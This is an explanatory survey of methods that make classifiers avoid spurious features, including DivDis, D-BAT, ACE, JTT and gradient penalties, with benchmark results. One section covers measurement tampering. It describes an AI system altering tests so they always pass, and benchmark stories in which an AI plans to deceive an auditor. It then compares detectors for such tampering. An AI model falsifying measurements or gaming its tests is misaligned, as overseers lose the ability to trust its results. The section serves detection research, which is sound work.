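| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |

The worst-group scores of ACE 0.5 and DivDis differ by less than the variation between runs, but ACE 0.5 leads by almost 18 points in the background column. Its heads separated the two features much more cleanly, although this helps little if the designer only wants to recognise birds. ACE 0.1, whose bound was far below the mix rate of about 0.5, was hardly better than ordinary training for the worst group, so a cautious bound can lose most of the benefit.

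In a second version of the test, one head was trained with background labels for the source photographs, so the counterexamples no longer misled it. This raised D-BAT's bird accuracy from 60.2% to 89.6% and its worst-group accuracy to 50.3%. Daniels and colleagues attribute the gain to the first network learning a cleaner background rule, which makes disagreement with it more useful for training the second. ACE 0.5 rose to 75.6% on the worst group, while DivDis stayed about the same at 66.9%. Labelling the backgrounds requires the designer to know which feature is spurious, and a designer who knows that could also use group DRO.

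### Selecting a model without target labels

Daniels and colleagues use the *total validation loss* to decide when to stop training and how much weight to give the disagreement loss. This measure adds the cross-entropy on held-out source data to the disagreement loss on held-out target data, each with a weight of 1, and requires no target labels. The disagreement weights they chose for training this way were between 1 and 8 for ACE and between 1 and 64 for DivDis.

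They also checked how well different validation losses predicted accuracy on the test data.

| Method | Total validation loss | Source validation loss alone |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Almost perfect predictor | Misleading: a lower loss went with more test errors |
| DivDis | Good only near the mix rate that the loss assumes | No clear relation |
| D-BAT | Good only near the mix rate that the loss assumes | Strong predictor |

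The pattern follows from the scoring result. As long as the bound holds, the correct pair can have a low ACE loss, so models can reduce the loss without making errors. With DivDis or D-BAT at the wrong mix rate, a model can reduce its total loss by producing false disagreements. On the original Waterbirds data, selecting D-BAT models by total validation loss gave extremely poor results, so the published figures are for models selected by source accuracy.

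It is less clear why a low source loss should be a bad sign for ACE, but the reason may be that both heads can fit the source labels most easily by using the simple feature. A head that has moved to the harder feature will make more mistakes on held-out source data but contribute more on target data.

### Choosing the bound

The same reasoning suggests a way to estimate the mix rate. Suppose an animal head and a background head each assign 99% probability to their answer on every one of the 100 desert photographs, 40 of which are conflicts. The table gives the average ACE loss per selected photograph.

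| Bound | Selected in each direction | Real conflicts among them | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 20 | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 20 | 1.55 |

The loss stays flat up to the true mix rate and then jumps. A designer could therefore train ACE with many bounds and keep the highest one that does not raise the validation loss much. Daniels and colleagues tried this on four image datasets, varying both the total bound and the minimum for the smaller group. The loss predicted the mix rate very well on the two composite-image datasets and moderately well on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.

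On real data the jump is gradual, so the designer needs a cut-off. Daniels and colleagues take the highest bound whose validation loss is within the lowest 20th percentile. This worked reasonably well on their four datasets, but they chose 20 after looking at the true mix rates and test accuracy on those datasets, so we can't tell whether it would work on a fifth. Elsewhere the paper describes the cut-off as 20% of the *range* of the losses, which is a different rule. If six of ten bounds have similar low losses and four have high ones, a cut-off at 20% of the range keeps all six, while the 20th percentile keeps about two. Under either rule, the designer has to train a model for every bound tried.

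The rule can also fail because the loss rises only if it is difficult for the heads to produce spurious disagreements. If they can disagree by using some unrelated property of the target photographs, the validation loss may stay low at a bound of 0.50 or 0.60, and the rule would then choose a bound that is too high.

### Detecting falsified measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement tampering, a problem in overseeing AI systems. Developers often train a system on measurements of an outcome because they cannot observe the outcome itself. A capable system could learn to falsify the measurements. For example, a coding system rewarded when its program passes a set of tests could learn to alter the tests so that they always pass. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for testing methods of detecting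 this.

Each dataset has a *trusted* part, where the measurements always match the true outcome, and an *untrusted* part, where some measurements are falsified. An example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the outcome was good and a *fake positive* if it was not. The detector has to give real positives higher scores than fake ones. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen real positive higher than a randomly chosen fake one.

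Each example in the "Diamond in a vault" dataset is a short Python program. A list representing the vault starts with a diamond in it, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each carry out several actions. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber has removed the diamond, but a hard rock passes the hardness test and altered code makes the other two tests pass. The training set has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs, and a tenth of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

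"Generated stories" contains stories by the language model GPT-4 about an AI system with a profit target and a deadline. The system describes its plan, and GPT-4 predicts what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records. GPT-4 also judges whether the company would really have the money, and this answer serves as the true outcome. In some stories the system plans to deceive the auditor. To make the task harder, Roger and colleagues included untrusted stories in which the system earns its profit by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering but isn't. The training set has only 3,825 stories, 11% of them trusted.

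In the trusted data, the intended feature (the real outcome) and the spurious feature (all measurements being positive) always match, so they are completely correlated. The untrusted data correspond to the desert photographs, and the fake positives are the examples where the features conflict. A diamond that is still in the vault almost always produces positive measurements, so the features conflict in only one direction and ACE needs only one of its two selected sets. The direction also shows which head to keep, because the head that follows the real outcome outputs "no" where the heads disagree. Lee and colleagues needed target labels or a person's inspection to make that choice.

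#### Probing for evidence of tampering

The strongest competing method relies on several measurements. If a program changes the vault's description to "Diamond" but does not fake the shine and hardness measurements, the measurements contradict each other, which suggests a failed attempt at tampering. Roger and colleagues first train a language model to predict all the measurements. They then freeze it and train a *probe*, a linear classifier on its internal representation, to distinguish examples with contradictory measurements from trusted ones. If the model represents successful and failed tampering similarly, the probe will also detect fake positives, where all the measurements agree.

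Daniels and colleagues ran ACE with a bound of 0.1 and compared it with this probe, with DivDis and with two simple baselines. One baseline learns only from the trusted data, and the other predicts whether all measurements will be positive. Averaged over eight runs, the probe had the highest AUROC on both datasets, 0.985 for the diamonds and 0.961 for the stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds. The gap was larger on the stories, but ACE still scored much higher than the baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines but scored lower than ACE, especially on the stories.

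The probe's scores are higher than the 0.95 and 0.86 that Roger and colleagues reported for it. Daniels and colleagues suspect this is due to chance differences in how the measurement predictor was trained, and they warn against comparing the two papers' figures directly.

ACE treats the untrusted examples as unlabelled, so it cannot use contradictory measurements as a sign of tampering. The untrusted examples are also harder than the trusted ones, whether or not anyone has tampered with them, so a head can learn to answer "no" for programs that merely look unfamiliar. The benchmark's design may add to the probe's lead on the diamonds, because its validation set leaves out programs in which someone tampers with a measurement but the diamond is safe. A method that detects tampering rather than theft is therefore not penalised.

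ACE plausibly has an advantage over the probe when a system is skilled enough never to leave a failed tampering attempt behind, because the probe needs traces of such attempts to learn from and ACE does not. The experiment did not test this, because both datasets contain contradictory measurements that the probe could use. Roger and colleagues' other two datasets, on altered texts and on the correctness of programs, lack strong evidence of failed tampering and would be a closer test. ACE may also not be fully independent of the untrusted measurements. If it started from the same measurement predictor as the probe, as the paper's description suggests, its network had already learned from them.

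ACE's bound of 0.1 was also close to the actual share of fake positives. A developer overseeing a real system would not know how often it falsifies its measurements, and if it did so in only 1% of cases, the loss would force the heads to disagree about many cases where it had not. Ranking inputs is also awkward with large models, which often process a batch in small pieces to save memory. Daniels and colleagues first run the whole batch to find the top k, then run each piece again to compute the gradients.

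### Limits, funding and the patent application

Daniels and colleagues name two basic limits of ACE. It is sensitive to the bound, and their procedure for choosing the bound is somewhat arbitrary and takes many training runs. The heads can also disagree based on features unrelated to the task, as long as they still fit the source labels. Daniels and colleagues suggest penalising differences between the network's representations of source and target data, so that a head cannot simply recognise the desert camera, but they have not tested this penalty with ACE.

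Aligned AI and the US National Institute on Aging each partly funded the work. Stuart Armstrong, the paper's second author, cofounded Aligned AI. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million and that a patent for ACE was pending. The company therefore has a financial interest in the method's success.

Prosecution Insights' *Systems and Methods for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models*, a page on a patent-tracking site, probably covers this application, though the ACE paper does not identify it. The claims describe a loss that rewards parts of a model for disagreeing on a subset of unlabelled data, and some specify the subset with maximal disagreement. In January 2026 a US examiner rejected all 20 claims as obvious. The rejection was not final, and the page showed no later step at the end of May 2026. The examiner relied on earlier patent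 documents rather than on DivDis or D-BAT. For the claims about maximal disagreement, the examiner cited a method that maximises *agreement* between altered copies of the same image. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how much ACE adds to the earlier disagreement losses.

Benoit and colleagues tested DivDis and D-BAT independently, but as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a comparable independent test of ACE.

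## Seeking diversity without target data

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all need unlabelled inputs on which the features conflict. A designer who has only the 1,000 labelled photographs of cows and camels, and none from the desert camera, may have no such inputs. Some researchers have tried to train diverse networks using only the training data, by comparing the networks' responses to small changes in an input, comparing their internal representations, or letting them disagree about difficult examples. Others generate the missing inputs.

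### Why networks can't simply disagree on the training set

Applying a disagreement loss to the labelled photographs instead of target data conflicts with fitting the labels, because two networks that fit every label agree on every labelled photograph.

Suppose that, for a labelled photograph of a cow, the first network gives "cow" a probability of 1 and the second gives it a probability of q. With a D-BAT penalty of weight α, the second network's total loss on this photograph is −log q − α log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 1/(1 + α). For α = 0.1 the best q is 0.91, and for α = 1 it is 0.5. The best q is the same whether the second network uses the animal or the background, so the penalty makes it less confident without favouring different features.

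*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) reports this conflict in negative correlation learning, an older method that penalises networks for making similar errors on the training data. One experiment used points in a plane that several different boundaries could separate. Two networks learned the same boundary when the penalty was weak, and one network's accuracy fell to chance when it was strong. With a carefully chosen penalty in between, the boundaries shifted within the region that contained training points but not outside it. On hospital records, a strong penalty produced one network that predicted death for every patient and another that predicted survival for every patient.

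### Fitting the labels only on average

The conflict goes away if only the average of the networks' predictions has to fit the labels, because individual networks can then disagree on the training set. This is called joint training, and Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023), studied why it works badly. They define an ensemble's diversity as the average loss of its members minus the loss of their averaged prediction, and train on

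L_β = average loss of the members − β · diversity.

At β = 0 each network trains independently, and at β = 1 the objective is only the loss of the averaged prediction. Above 1, training could lower the objective without limit by increasing diversity.

Suppose two networks both predict 0.8 where the correct value is 1. Their squared error is 0.04 and their diversity is zero. If one network adds 5 to its output and the other subtracts 5, the average and its error stay the same, but the diversity rises to 25. The joint loss does not discourage such offsets, even though neither network has learned anything new.

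Jeffares and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. On tabular datasets, subtracting each network's constant offset typically removed about half of the diversity that joint training had produced. Leaving out some of the networks at test time raised the error sharply, because the offsets no longer cancelled. On ImageNet, joint training was worse than independent training for all eight architectures tested, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. On two smaller image datasets, joint training also produced a larger gap between training and test loss.

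These experiments used ordinary test data, so they don't measure reliance on spurious features. But a classifier that relies on the background still does so after a constant is added to its output. The problem appeared mainly when β was close to 1, so a partly joint loss may be usable.

### Comparing input gradients

Ross and colleagues proposed comparing how networks *respond* to changes in a training input instead of comparing their answers. The gradient ∇f(x) of a network's output with respect to its input shows how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. If we change x by a small step ε in the direction that raises the output of a second network g the most, the output of f changes by approximately

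f(x + ε∇g(x)) − f(x) ≈ ε ∇f(x) · ∇g(x).

The change is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. The training loss therefore adds a penalty for each pair of networks equal to the average of cos²(∇f(x), ∇g(x)) over the training inputs. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the dot product ∇f · ∇g, with the gradient of each network's highest class score.

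Suppose two numbers describe each photograph, one for the animal and one for the background. Two networks classify a cow on grass correctly, but the first network's output depends only on the background number, with gradient (0, 2). The table shows the penalty for different choices of the second network.

| What the second network responds to | Gradient | Dot product | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
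| Background | (0, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| Background, in the opposite direction | (0, −2) | −4 | 1 |
| Animal and background equally | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Animal | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The squared cosine penalises opposite responses as much as identical ones, as mutual information does in DivDis. Ross and colleagues show that if we add tiny random changes to an input, the resulting changes in the two outputs have mutual information −½ ln(1 − cos²). DivDis makes predictions independent across many target photographs, while the gradient penalty does so across small variations of each training photograph.

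The dot product is lowest when two networks respond in opposite ways, so it can reward a network that still depends on the background. It also falls if the networks become less sensitive to everything. It has nevertheless worked better on images. According to the supplement to *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, none of the other similarity measures tried, including cosine distance, did better.

Gradients are useful here because the labels fix each network's output at a training point but not its gradient there. Near a training point x₀, the output is roughly f(x₀) + (x − x₀) · ∇f(x₀), so networks with different gradients give increasingly different answers as x moves away from x₀. The method assumes that these local differences still matter at the target inputs. A cow on sand differs from a cow on grass in thousands of pixels, and a linear approximation may be poor that far from x₀.

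Ross and colleagues tested the method on five tabular datasets by training on the half of the points nearest the centre and testing on the rest. On two of the datasets, the method's AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.92 and 0.87 for independently trained networks. On the other three, the difference was at most 0.01. In predicting hospital deaths from about a million patient visits, the penalty made no difference, but with only 1,000 training examples it raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.711. This makes sense if more rules fit a small training set.

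High blood levels of creatinine and urea nitrogen both indicate kidney failure. The ordinary hospital networks used urea nitrogen and learned a slightly negative link between creatinine and death, which confused the intensive-care doctors who looked at the results. One of the networks trained with the gradient penalty instead learned that high creatinine raises the risk of death.

### Many networks for a few features

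Teney and colleagues tested the dot-product penalty on four-part collages like those Lee and colleagues used for DivDis. The table shows the accuracy of the best network for each feature, and chance accuracy is 50%.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks with different random seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 networks with the gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
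| 32 networks with the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 networks with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

With 96 networks, Teney and colleagues' method scores higher than DivDis with four heads on the three harder features, and it uses no unlabelled data in training. But the scores in the table assume a perfect choice among the 96 networks. Making that choice still requires outside information, though a small labelled set from the target distribution or an expert's inspection might be enough.

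The gains on ordinary photographs were smaller. In one dataset, the classifier has to recognise activities such as climbing in places not seen in training. The best of 64 networks scored 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without it. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where the test style is missing from the training data, the best network's average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. The method did no better than independent training on Waterbirds-CC in the DivDis experiments.

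### The fixed encoder

For photographs, Teney and colleagues trained small classifiers instead of complete networks. A fixed, pretrained network, the *encoder*, turns each photograph into a list of features, which the classifiers take as input. The penalty compares gradients with respect to these features instead of the pixels. This setup lets training run on a laptop, but, as Pagliardini and colleagues point out, the classifiers cannot recover a feature if simplicity bias has already made the encoder discard it.

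Training the encoder along with the classifiers does not solve the problem, because the encoder could copy one feature into several places, as Teney and colleagues point out in *Predicting is not Understanding*. Suppose it stores the background as both feature 1 and feature 2, and each classifier uses a different one. Their gradients are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the penalty is zero even though both classifiers depend entirely on the background.

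The method therefore works only if the encoder already represents the animal separately from the background. An encoder pretrained on a large, varied set of images may well do so. In that case, the pretraining images, which probably include animals in many settings, supply some of the information that target data would otherwise provide.

### Gradients that point away from natural images

Without an encoder, a network can satisfy the penalty too easily. An image has thousands of pixels, and therefore thousands of directions at right angles to one another, most of which do not correspond to anything that changes in real photographs. On the collages, *Predicting is not Understanding* found that networks trained with the penalty alone each relied on one or a few isolated pixels. When Teney and colleagues trained the networks one after another, each new network relied on another pixel of the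 same digit and never on another part of the collage. Training all of them together worked better, although Pagliardini and colleagues found simultaneous training unstable for D-BAT.

The later paper therefore adds a second penalty,

‖proj(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x)‖²,

where proj keeps only the part of the gradient that corresponds to natural variation in images. A separate model learns this variation from examples. With both penalties and some fine-tuning, eight networks were enough to reach 90.9% on the house numbers, 81.4% on the clothing and 67.4% on the photographs. With eight networks and only the dot-product penalty, accuracy on the house numbers was 53.5% in this paper, far below the 82.1% in the earlier one, so the number of networks needed seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

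However, this improvement brings back unlabelled target data, because the examples that define natural variation should ideally resemble the target data. For the collages, these examples were the training and test images together, which included every combination of the four features. If the examples were only cows on grass and camels on sand, the model could learn that animal and background always change together, and the penalty would then discourage a network from responding to the animal alone.

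### Comparing representations

Pace, Russo and Shanahan (2020), in *Learning Diverse Representations for Fast Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, also begin with cows and camels, but compare the networks' internal representations. Let h_i be the output of network i just before its final layer. Their penalty is the *conditional total correlation*

TC(h₁, ..., h_n | Y) = E_Y [ KL( p(h₁, ..., h_n | Y) ‖ Π_i p(h_i | Y) ) ],

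where Y is the label and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. For two networks, this is the mutual information that remains once we know the label.

Conditioning on the label avoids the conflict that makes ordinary disagreement impossible on the training set. If two representations both determine a balanced two-class label, they must share at least ln 2, or about 0.693, nats of information. Penalizing all shared information would therefore conflict with fitting the labels, but penalizing only the information shared within each class need not.

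To estimate the penalty, Pace and colleagues train a critic network to tell whether representations come from the same image or from different images with the same label. They train the main networks to make this difficult. Reordering a network's internal units does not change its function, so a simple unit-by-unit comparison would not work. Total correlation does not depend on the order of the units.

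The main test used a version of Coloured MNIST with two classes, low and high digits. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that used only the digit could reach at most 75% accuracy. The colour matched the label on 85% of the training images. On test images where only the digit was informative, the better of two networks scored 69.8%, compared with 50.3% for ordinary training and 66.6% for a penalty that did not condition on the label. With five networks, the best score fell to 61.8%.

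The method assumes that nothing except the label connects the two features. In photographs, the time of day could break this assumption by affecting the brightness of both the cow and the grass. Pace and colleagues tested such a violation by adding a hidden variable that rotated the digits and altered the colours. The better network still scored 71.4%. Conditioning on the label mattered more, as the version without it reached only 65.3%.

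Neither test involved complete correlation, which may be harder for this method. In the first test, two networks that both use colour are wrong on the same 15% of the training images, so their answers share 0.42 nats of information within each class. A digit network and a colour network share none, so the penalty can distinguish the two pairs. With complete correlation, two networks that record only "grass" or "sand" give the same output for every image in a class, so their penalty is also zero. The penalty can reflect their shared use of the background only if they also keep details such as the shade of the grass, and training can remove those details.

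Choosing between the networks again required labels, and Pace and colleagues used labelled images from the new distribution for both this choice and tuning. The supplement to *Evading the Simplicity Bias* also criticises Coloured MNIST as too easy, because the colour is stored in separate channels and the network doesn't have to disentangle it from the digit.

### Disagreeing about difficult training examples

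Rubinstein and colleagues' Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED) applies a disagreement loss to the training set, but concentrates it on the examples that are hard for the networks. It makes three changes to D-BAT.

The main change is a weight for each training example n in a batch B:

w_n = ℓ_n / (average of ℓ over B)²,

where ℓ_n is the loss of the networks' averaged prediction. Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.6 early in training. Their average is 1, so the weights equal the losses, and the last example receives 90% of the total weight. Later, when all four losses have fallen to a tenth of these values, the weights are 1, 1, 2 and 36. The last example has the same share as before, but the penalty is ten times as strong. The networks can therefore learn the labels first and disagree later.

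The other changes reduce the computation needed for training. Each step applies the penalty to one random pair of networks instead of all pairs, and training updates only the last two layers of a pretrained network.

JTT also selects hard examples, but repeats them so that the second network learns their labels. With partial correlation, these should include the 50 cows on sand and camels on grass. SED keeps the ordinary loss on the labels but also rewards one network for predicting "camel" for a cow on sand while another predicts "cow". This discards some of the information that JTT uses when the label is right, but should do less harm than repeating the error when the label is wrong. With complete correlation, the hard examples might be blurred photographs of cows on grass, and two networks that classify by background could disagree about those without learning anything about animals.

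Rubinstein and colleagues tested sets of four networks on the standard version of Waterbirds. DivDis and D-BAT also used the validation images as unlabelled data.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Best single network | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| D-BAT | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| DivDis | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| SED | 83.5% | 80.6% |

SED came fairly close to DivDis without any extra data. Its averaged predictions were slightly better than those of DivDis, but DivDis still did better when a designer could choose a single network.

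On ImageNet, SED improved on the older losses, but applying the penalty to a random pair of networks at each step may explain much of the gain. Rubinstein and colleagues varied how many of five networks the penalty included at each step. The table shows accuracy on difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) and on drawings and other renderings (ImageNet-R).

| Networks in the penalty at each step | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Seconds per epoch |
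|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.4% | 48.1% | 53 |
| 3 | 41.4% | 47.4% | 388 |
| 4 | 40.3% | 46.8% | 423 |
| All 5 | 37.6% | 44.9% | 585 |

A single ordinary network scored 37.9% and 44.7%, so the gain disappeared when the penalty covered every pair. Rubinstein and colleagues also noticed that random selection sometimes made the networks differ and perform better even without a disagreement loss, so the hard examples alone do not account for the improvement.

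The highest diversity figures can also come from networks that are useless as classifiers. In one version, five networks gave five different answers to almost every slightly corrupted photograph, while independently trained networks gave about one. But the five networks disagreed just as much on ordinary validation photographs, where their accuracy was 1.0%. Rubinstein and colleagues had chosen this version for detecting corrupted images. A strong enough penalty therefore brings back the conflict with the labels.

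### Generating the missing inputs

The remaining option is to make inputs on which the features conflict. Pagliardini and colleagues did this in a small example with points in a plane. They generated the unlabelled points using *adversarial perturbations*, which are changes to an input chosen to alter a network's output. If a change switches the first network's output from "cow" to "camel", a second network that disagrees with it must still output "cow". With these points, D-BAT found a more complex boundary than ordinary training did.

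With two-dimensional data, any change that crosses the first network's decision boundary changes one of the two real features. In a photograph, however, a pattern of pixels too faint to notice can be enough to cross the boundary. The second network could then ignore that pattern and still use the background, much as the gradient penalty can produce networks that rely on isolated pixels.

DiffDiv uses a diffusion model to produce images with new combinations of features. Scimeca, Rubinstein and others described it in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023), and Rubinstein and colleagues cite it as an earlier attempt to generate the data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images and can then turn pure noise into a new image. These images do not need labels, unlike generated counterexamples for upsampling, because a disagreement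 loss only compares the networks' predictions.

A model trained only on images of cows on grass and camels on sand would never produce a cow on sand if it reproduced its training distribution exactly. New combinations can appear only if the model has learned what cows and sand look like but has not fully learned which animal goes with which background. This is plausible if it builds images from parts it learned separately, or if its training stops early. More training or a larger model could make the images more realistic but the new combinations rarer. The features must also be separable. For example, it is easier to put a cow in front of another background than to separate its shape from its colour.

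The share of new combinations determines the mix rate, which should guide the choice of disagreement loss. Without labels, the designer would have to estimate the mix rate by inspecting a sample of the images.

A much larger collection of images probably includes cows on beaches, and a model trained on it can generate such an image on request. The information then comes from that collection, and the designer has to know that the background is the problem to request the image. The request also supplies the label, so the designer could add the image to the training set as an ordinary counterexample, without any disagreement loss.

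## Upsampling and disagreement tested on the same data

JTT learns from labelled counterexamples, while DivDis learns from unlabelled inputs on which the features conflict. DivDis should therefore do better when the source data contain no counterexamples, and JTT should catch up as the number of counterexamples grows. Lee and colleagues tested this in the DivDis paper, one of the few to report scores for both kinds of method.

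### Adding counterexamples to the source data

The test used the composite images of digits and vehicles, with the vehicle as the intended feature. Lee and colleagues made several versions of the source data, each with a different *mix ratio* between 0 and 1. At a mix ratio of 0, the digit zero always appears with a car and the digit one always appears with a truck, so digit and vehicle are completely correlated. At a mix ratio of 1, the source data have the same distribution as the target data, in which digit and vehicle are unrelated.

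The mix ratio describes the labelled source data, while the mix rate is the share of conflicts in the *target* data. This experiment varied only the mix ratio and kept the mix rate at about 0.5, the value that suits DivDis best. If the mix ratio is the share of source images drawn from the target distribution, about half of the images drawn are counterexamples. A mix ratio of 0.1 then makes about 5% of the source images counterexamples, the same share as in the partially correlated cow photographs.

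With a mix ratio of 0, DivDis scored above 75%, while ordinary training, JTT and group DRO did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. DivDis used one target label to choose between its heads. It still had room for improvement, since Shah and colleagues had reached 95.4% with the vehicles alone.

The gap closed at higher mix ratios, but this is weak evidence for upsampling. As the ratio approaches 1, the digit stops predicting the label, so using it doesn't reduce the loss even in ordinary training. Datasets with a small share of counterexamples, such as Waterbirds and CelebA, are a better test of JTT.

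### Complete correlation in photographs and text

Lee and colleagues also ran JTT and group DRO on their "-CC" datasets, from which they had removed all counterexamples. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Each CelebA task name lists the intended feature first, then the spurious one. Guessing would give 33.3% on MultiNLI-CC and 50% on the others.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
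|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 7.0% (60.5%) | 26.5% (44.6%) | 47.1% (55.6%) | 82.4% (87.6%) |
| CelebA-CC, open mouth and lipstick | 57.0% (70.9%) | 51.2% (71.4%) | 59.3% (71.6%) | 85.6% (90.8%) |
| CelebA-CC, attractiveness and smiling | 41.1% (73.1%) | 59.8% (78.7%) | 61.3% (71.6%) | 68.5% (79.5%) |
| CelebA-CC, wavy hair and high cheekbones | 71.9% (87.0%) | 34.0% (64.8%) | 83.7% (88.2%) | 67.1% (80.6%) |
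| CelebA-CC, heavy make-up and big lips | 23.0% (63.9%) | 49.3% (67.4%) | 21.7% (65.0%) | 73.5% (84.8%) |
| MultiNLI-CC | 22.8% (53.2%) | 40.5% (80.0%) | 39.8% (79.1%) | 71.5% (79.9%) |

DivDis had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of the six tasks. The exception was wavy hair, where both ordinary training and group DRO did better. Ordinary training scored 71.9% on that task, so the network probably already relied more on the hair than on the cheekbones, which would leave a disagreement loss little to correct.

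The average accuracies on Waterbirds-CC suggest that JTT and group DRO do not improve on ordinary training, although they seem to. Half of the target photographs show a bird on its unusual background. Group DRO got at least 47.1% of these right, so with an overall accuracy of 55.6% it got at most 64% of the other half right, whereas a classifier that used only the background would get all of that half right. The network had evidently learned little about either the bird or the background. Such a network can still beat a background-only classifier on the worst group, because guessing gets about half of every group right.

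The same calculation gives at most 63% for JTT, but its score is less certain. A second table in the paper lists JTT's results on the first two CelebA tasks as 26.5% and 51.2%, instead of 51.2% and 59.8%, so one of the tables must contain a copying error. JTT is well behind DivDis on both tasks in either table.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later repeated the upsampling half of this comparison in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, which also introduces their own method, SupER. They are a different team from the one that developed JTT. They tested upsampling and related methods on Waterbirds with 95% and with 100% correlation, but their main comparison has no disagreement method.

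| Worst-group accuracy | 95% correlation | 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 73.1% | 58.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| JTT | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| Weighting groups equally | 89.3% | 56.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |

JTT lost 25 points without counterexamples in the training data, and group DRO lost almost 31. JTT was still 15 points ahead of ordinary training, which is surprising for a method that depends on counterexamples. Class balancing probably explains most of this lead. Under complete correlation, each label has only one group, so weighting the groups equally is the same as weighting the classes equally. Equal weighting alone gave 56.4%. The remaining five points are within the variation between JTT's runs. On MetaShift, another collection of photographs whose test groups are missing from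 the training data, JTT averaged 67.5% and ordinary training 67.3%.

Unlike JTT and DivDis, SupER uses the name of the general category that the labels describe, here "bird", which the designer supplies. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, produces a heat map of the regions that fit this word, and SupER trains its classifier to rely on the same regions. Liu, Liu and colleagues point out that if the task were to classify backgrounds, the completely correlated photographs and their numerical labels would be the same, and only the name of the category would differ.

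### Partial correlation and two ways of tuning

For the original Waterbirds and CelebA data, Lee and colleagues compared their DivDis results with the scores Liu and colleagues had published for JTT and two related methods. The table shows worst-group test accuracy under two ways of choosing each method's settings.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for average |
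|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 85.6% | 55.0% | 81.0% | 55.0% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 62.0% | 36.1% |

The columns tuned for the worst group show what a method can achieve when the designer has group labels for validation. The other columns are tuned for average accuracy, which requires only ordinary labels, so they are closer to what a designer could expect without knowing which spurious feature to look for.

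With group labels, JTT and DivDis were about equal on Waterbirds, and JTT was 26 points ahead on CelebA. Without the labels, JTT fell behind on both datasets. Its 62.5% on Waterbirds is below the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues obtained with ordinary training tuned for the worst group. They found that tuning for average accuracy usually led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large parameters. Both changes make it easier for the second network to memorise the repeated examples.

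Average accuracy on Waterbirds may not mean the same thing in the two papers. Liu and colleagues report an average test accuracy of 97.3% for ordinary training, with 99.3%, 96.3%, 73.3% and 72.6% in the four groups. The average matches the group accuracies only if each group is weighted by its share of the *training* data, where counterexamples make up 5%. Half of the test photographs are counterexamples, so the unweighted average over them would be about 86%. If Liu and colleagues also used the weighted average for tuning, relying on the background would have lowered a network's score very little. Lee and colleagues describe their tuning criterion as average accuracy on target data, where counterexamples would count for half. Part of DivDis's 18.5-point lead on Waterbirds may therefore come from a more informative tuning criterion.

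DivDis scored 55.0% on CelebA with both tuning criteria, so the choice between them cannot explain the low score, and Lee and colleagues offer no explanation. The score is little better than the 47.2% that Liu and colleagues report for ordinary training, and far worse than the 82.9% that Idrissi and colleagues reached by sampling each class equally often. DivDis did better on the CelebA-CC tasks, but those use other facial attributes and have no counterexamples, so the results do not conflict.

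### What each method received

The comparison was unfair because each method received information that the other did not. DivDis trained on unlabelled target inputs, which JTT cannot use. The Waterbirds target photographs also have the mix rate that suits DivDis best.

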